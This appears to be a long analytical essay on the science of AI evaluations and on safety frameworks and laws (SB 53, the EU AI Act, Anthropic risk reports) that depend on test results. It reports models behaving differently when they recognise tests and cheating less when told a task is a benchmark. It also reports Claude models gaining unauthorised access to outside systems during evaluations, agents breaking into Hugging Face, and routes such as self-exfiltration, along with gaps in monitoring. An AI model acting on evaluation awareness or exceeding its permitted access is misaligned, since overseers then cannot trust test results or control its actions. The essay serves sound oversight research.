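Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model may underperform on tests of dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than it is. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of safety, because the model may behave differently with users.

If a model passes 1,000 trials but recognises 400 of them as tests, a cautious reader might disregard those 400, which raises the 3/n bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.5%. Even 0.5% may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it, and the trials it doesn't recognise may be those with the least at stake.

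Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the findings in the system card. At very high reasoning effort, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI later added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

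A model can recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour much. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 recognised tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. By November, a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), had reported a less reassuring result. When peralice added a line to a task to tell the models it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and these figures cover one deliberately tempting task. The result is a good reason to repeat the comparison on many tasks, but it doesn't justify discarding every good result for the model.

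*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) asks developers to publish the same comparison. Anthropic had reported signs of evaluation awareness influencing a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but cheema objects that the system card gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The direction matters because a model that thinks a situation is artificial may also act more carelessly than it would in a real one, and the test would then exaggerate the danger.

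When OpenAI excluded every task in its Codex simulation where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. Test awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might.

### Calls for a science of evaluations

These weaknesses have led researchers to argue that evaluation needs the standards of a mature science. Apollo Research made an early and influential case for this in January 2024. It cited a finding that small changes in prompt formatting could shift some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It compared evaluation to aviation in the early twentieth century, when planes did not yet fly reliably. It proposed that researchers in a mature field should know what each test measures, how much of the range of possible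 inputs it covers and whether others can reproduce the result.

Evaluation researchers who replied in the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) welcomed the call but cautioned against reinventing what already exists. The caution was reasonable, since psychologists long ago developed the idea of construct validity for testing traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements: measurements must apply to real-world performance, researchers must keep refining them, and institutions must exist to run and enforce them. Refining a measurement includes changing what it measures. Work on car safety focused first on drivers' errors, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe later covered pedestrians and cyclists too. Similarly,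 an AI developer might discover after release that users misunderstand the working code its model writes, and then add a test of how readable that code is.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) shows that benchmarks often fell far short of such standards. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that they measured their stated concept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% selected any items at random from a defined range of tasks, which a calculation like the 3/n bound requires.

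Test items chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles larger numbers. The researchers recommend, among other things, defining precisely what the test is meant to measure, sampling items to represent the whole task and checking that unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, don't affect the score.

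By late 2026, developers and institutes had put some of this into practice. OpenAI's card for Astra gives 95% confidence intervals for some jailbreak tests, and half the prompts in those tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training. The card also includes outside evaluators' results and doubts. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has released a tool called optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Desai and colleagues have checked whether benchmarks of the same concept agree. Outside evaluators still have too little time, and better methods do not make up for giving one only three days.

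Better science can help most with risks that are called unmeasurable only because nobody has tested for them yet. It can help somewhat with risks that are hard to put in numbers, by making testers' judgements more consistent and severity scales easier to defend. It can't settle what people mean by a contested word. In Bean and colleagues' review, 47.8% of the benchmarks that defined their concept used a contested definition, and harmlessness is one of the examples. Before release, science can help least with effects that arise only when many people use a system for months. Simulations built on past conversations help if future use resembles past use, but people may use a new product differently.

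### The comparison with aviation and medicine

Defenders of test-based assurance can reply that no field tests everything. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines on limited evidence, and most people are right to trust both. The 3/n bound applies to drug trials too. If none of 3,000 patients has a reaction, it could still affect one person in 1,000. It would be odd to demand proof of safety only from AI developers.

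The reply is sound but incomplete, because these fields do not rely on the tests alone. Weidinger and colleagues describe their other safeguards. Drug developers test in stages so that few people face the early risks, and aircraft designers use simulation before anyone flies. After a drug is approved, doctors, patients and manufacturers report harm to public databases. Such reports helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. US regulators kept testing cars after they went on sale, and by the early 1980s they had forced the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres.

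Engineers also leave a margin for what they don't know, such as by building a part to bear several times the expected load. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests treating a benchmark's failure rate as the minimum users will experience and adding a similar margin. A developer with a bound of 0.3% might then plan for 3%. This tenfold margin is only an example, and nobody yet has the record of past failures needed to tell whether it is the right size.

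AI systems also differ from aircraft and pills in ways that make a passed test go out of date sooner. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers design AI systems for open-ended use and that the same input can produce different outputs. An AI system may behave differently because it is being tested, which a medicine does not. A developer that compares its tests to those for aircraft or medicines should be able to show the other safeguards too: a staged release, a way for users' reports to reach someone with the power to act, and a withdrawal procedure that works as quickly as OpenAI's did for GPT-4o.

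## Judging company policies and laws that rest on test results

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards or release to the results of risk assessment. It commits the developer to a response before the results come in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, lists frameworks from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some laws now require such frameworks, so flaws in a company's tests can also weaken the law.

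### From a threshold to a decision

A framework typically names a severe risk and sets a threshold, often a level of ability at which the risk would become serious. The developer tests its models against the threshold and, if a model crosses it, adds safeguards or delays release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, quotes the threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of such automation. Anthropic treats this as an early warning. It is more worried about a runaway process that multiplies effective scale by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. By the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to be logging all critical AI development and having AI check the logs for problems. It also plans ambitious security projects,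 systematic alignment assessments, and internal testers who find more jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes.

A policy's rule for unclear evidence matters as much as its threshold. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 42 out of 100 (invented numbers). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 52%. A developer that acts only when tests show the model has crossed the threshold would release it, while one that acts unless tests rule this out would wait. The second rule is much stricter, because failing to find an ability does not by itself show that the model lacks it. OpenAI applied something like the second rule in August 2026, when it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,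 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic reworded two in its August report, and Mowshowitz thinks the one for new biological weapons now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human expertise, not other ways it might help someone make them. He expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even if it falls short of a threshold. Anyone comparing two verdicts from the same company should first check that the thresholds match.

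### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it, but sets no test or pass mark. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it handles risks from internal use. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

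California's SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. It has no approval step, so the state does not clear models for sale based on test results. If a developer's promises rest on poor benchmarks, the law penalises breaking them but does nothing to improve the benchmarks.

Its definition of catastrophe excludes more risks than its approach to testing does. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would be very hard to fit into that definition because it could harm many users in separate incidents.

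New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027, takes a similar approach. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit's value depends on the claims the auditor has to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without learning whether those tests measured the risk in question.

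The criticism that policies rely on evaluations applies most strongly in the European Union, where the AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must define measurable risk tiers for these four, but may use different criteria for other risks where tiers don't suit. A developer who needs a measurable tier for manipulation could easily start to treat whatever the tier measures as the whole of manipulation, which is close to Yankelovich's second step. But the code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, modelling of how harm could come about, a safety margin and monitoring after release.

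| Duty | Examples | Does it rest on test results? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes |
| Publish a framework and follow it | SB 53, RAISE Act | Only as far as the developer's framework does |
| Report serious incidents | SB 53 (15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger); RAISE Act (72 hours); EU code (2 to 15 days, depending on the harm) | No, but someone has to notice the incident |
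| Undergo an independent audit | SB 315 | Depends on what the auditor examines |

Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for and cover models that outsiders never see. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that companies' published evaluations may not have represented the settings where the models were used. Chan also said that companies had been running models internally without key safeguards.

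### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects more broadly to overseeing AI by measurement. It argues that the tests are not independent of the models, because the same competition and incentives shape both. Developers compete on public benchmarks, learn what evaluators look for and adapt. The essay compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Unlike Volkswagen's software, an AI model can learn to perform for a test without anyone intending it.

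The essay overstates how directly this happens. It describes models as adapting during an evaluation, but a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and the adaptation comes through training. Test items may leak into the training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, or a developer may train on the same signal it tests with, as OpenAI did with users' ratings of GPT-4o. Developers can prevent some of this. Gasser and colleagues accept that stricter protocols help, but they maintain that no protocol can remove the problem.

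Their alternative has three parts. The first is to govern by a procedure instead of a fixed target. Engineers, independent researchers and affected users would review, for example, a platform's AI that maximises user engagement by promoting divisive posts, and ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. The second is to keep several measures separate, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on another. For a hiring system, these might be accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability when the applicants change. The third is to study why metrics fail. Overseers would watch for warning signs, such as sudden top scores or benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. Every major evaluation framework would carry a sunset clause, under which a benchmark lapses unless someone shows it still works. A body whose main job is checking the tests, not the models, would run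 these reviews.

This answers the McNamara fallacy better than better benchmarks would, because reviewers can consider a harm that has no metric. The essay is less specific about who would do the work, and it says that existing institutions can't yet do it. A sunset clause could also leave a developer facing no test at all if a benchmark lapses and nothing replaces it, so the law should say what happens in the meantime. The safer default is to treat the risk as unassessed and keep the stricter safeguards in place.

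### Stating and defending the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart offer a narrower remedy in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They would make developers state the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them as part of the case for safety. Three are especially important:

- The developer has thought of all the important ways in which the model could cause serious harm.
- The test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous activity.
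- The evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

A developer that uses today's test results to vouch for future models must make further assumptions about how abilities will grow. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. They conclude that regulation based on evaluations should halt development if the tests show unacceptable danger or if the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions.

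If many of the assumptions are weak, the second condition would require a strict regulator to stop a great deal of work on models that may be harmless. A regulator could allow more of this work by matching the standard of proof to the stakes, but somebody would still have to decide what proof is adequate. The proposal makes developers expose their own judgements to criticism, which is useful even where no regulator can halt the work.

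### Anthropic's misalignment rating

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are arguments about how much risk its models pose. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "very low". The August *Risk Report* rated it "low", which is a higher level of risk. The categories differed slightly, because February's threat model was "sabotage" and August's was "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

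The main reason for the change was a set of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the first scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

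The fourth incident therefore happened before Anthropic issued its "very low" rating, and the company did not know about it for about seven months. The incidents are evidence about Claude's behaviour and also about Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour, on which its assurance partly relies. As Mowshowitz reads the August report, its authors thought their arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because they had become less certain.

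The argument behind the rating has eight main claims, and test results support only part of it. To show that hidden, widespread misalignment is very unlikely, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. Another claim, that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient, is a judgement that no score could establish.

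Mowshowitz rejects that judgement. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code to help a later model. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out these eight means little if the real danger is a ninth, and that the list focuses on intentional harm. Mowshowitz sees the harm in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as mostly incidental to something else the agents were pursuing. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the report's three core threat models leave out cyberattacks, even though cybersecurity incidents prompted the change in rating.

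A simpler problem is that the ratings are inconsistent. One of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". Mowshowitz points out that this rules out an overall rating of "very low", because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

Anthropic also relies on monitoring to catch misbehaviour, and it does have figures for that. By Mowshowitz's account, a second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tested categories it also discards most of the real cases. Staff then read around 50 records a week. Outsiders can learn more from these figures than from a statement that monitoring is strong, because the figures show where it falls short.

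In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

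A model can receive the same safety rating either because its abilities are limited or because it is well aligned. The first reason holds only until abilities grow, whereas good alignment might carry over to the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

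### A threshold that no test can read

The February report also rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that AI might substantially speed up research before being able to automate it fully.

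METR nevertheless agreed with the rating because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. A reader who checks only whether METR agreed would miss that the report's argument for the rating was poor.

By August, Anthropic had a new test called CoBench, in which a model tries to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic's strongest model, an unreleased system called Model 2, scored 62.8%. The company thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. But the policy's threshold is automation doubling the pace of progress, which could happen well before AI replaces all of those staff. To tell whether it has happened, someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without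 AI, and a benchmark can help with that estimate but isn't enough on its own.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

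### The case for keeping tests in the rules

Tests can still be useful in policies and laws because they can show that a danger is real, and such a finding is hard to dispute.

Outsiders can also check numbers, as METR did when it caught the miscounted survey response. Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so nobody can check a rating of "low" in the same way. Cotra, who works on investigations at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers don't have to trust anyone's judgement on hard scientific questions.

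The most serious worry about unmeasured judgement is that staff who want to release a model can usually find a reason to discount an awkward finding. A threshold fixed in advance at least makes such exceptions visible, and SB 53 makes them more visible by requiring developers to justify changes.

Judgement can also err on the side of caution. In August, Anthropic moved to a worse rating although it thought its formal argument might still support the better one. In the same report, quoted by Axios, it said that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A rule based only on those tests would have registered no change.

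A reasonable compromise is to block a release after a bad test score, however confident the staff are, and to allow serious staff concerns to block one even when the scores are good. This would cause some needless delays. Delays could be harmful when a model could help defend against attacks already under way, so the framework should specify who weighs the delay against the risk.

### What a reviewer should require

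The developer should state its assumptions, including mundane ones about how it runs its systems. Tests of a safeguard are of little use if it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for one group of users for eleven months. No benchmark of the filters' accuracy would have revealed this, but an assurance that listed "the filters are running for all users" as an assumption would have given someone a reason to check.

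A developer should list the risks it did not test for and say why. If it has not built a test yet, it should give a date by which one will exist. If a risk can't be measured numerically, it should name the people who assessed it. An empty list is a bad sign, since no developer has tested for everything.

Someone must be able to stop a release on qualitative grounds. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches on such grounds, but a reviewer needs to know who decides, what they see and whether anyone can overrule them. The same applies to internal use. Anthropic now reviews models before deploying them internally, and first used Model 2 only in places with better controls. Mowshowitz reports that this review is much shorter and is mostly discussions among key staff. A reviewer should ask for a record of any objections and what happened to them.

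A developer should say what evidence would change its verdict. Anthropic partly does this by acknowledging that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. A more useful statement would say what Anthropic would do if it observed evidence of such capabilities, and would name that evidence, such as a model completing a forbidden task while a monitor reads its reasoning. The verdict should also lapse if the tests behind it stop distinguishing a stronger model from a weaker one.
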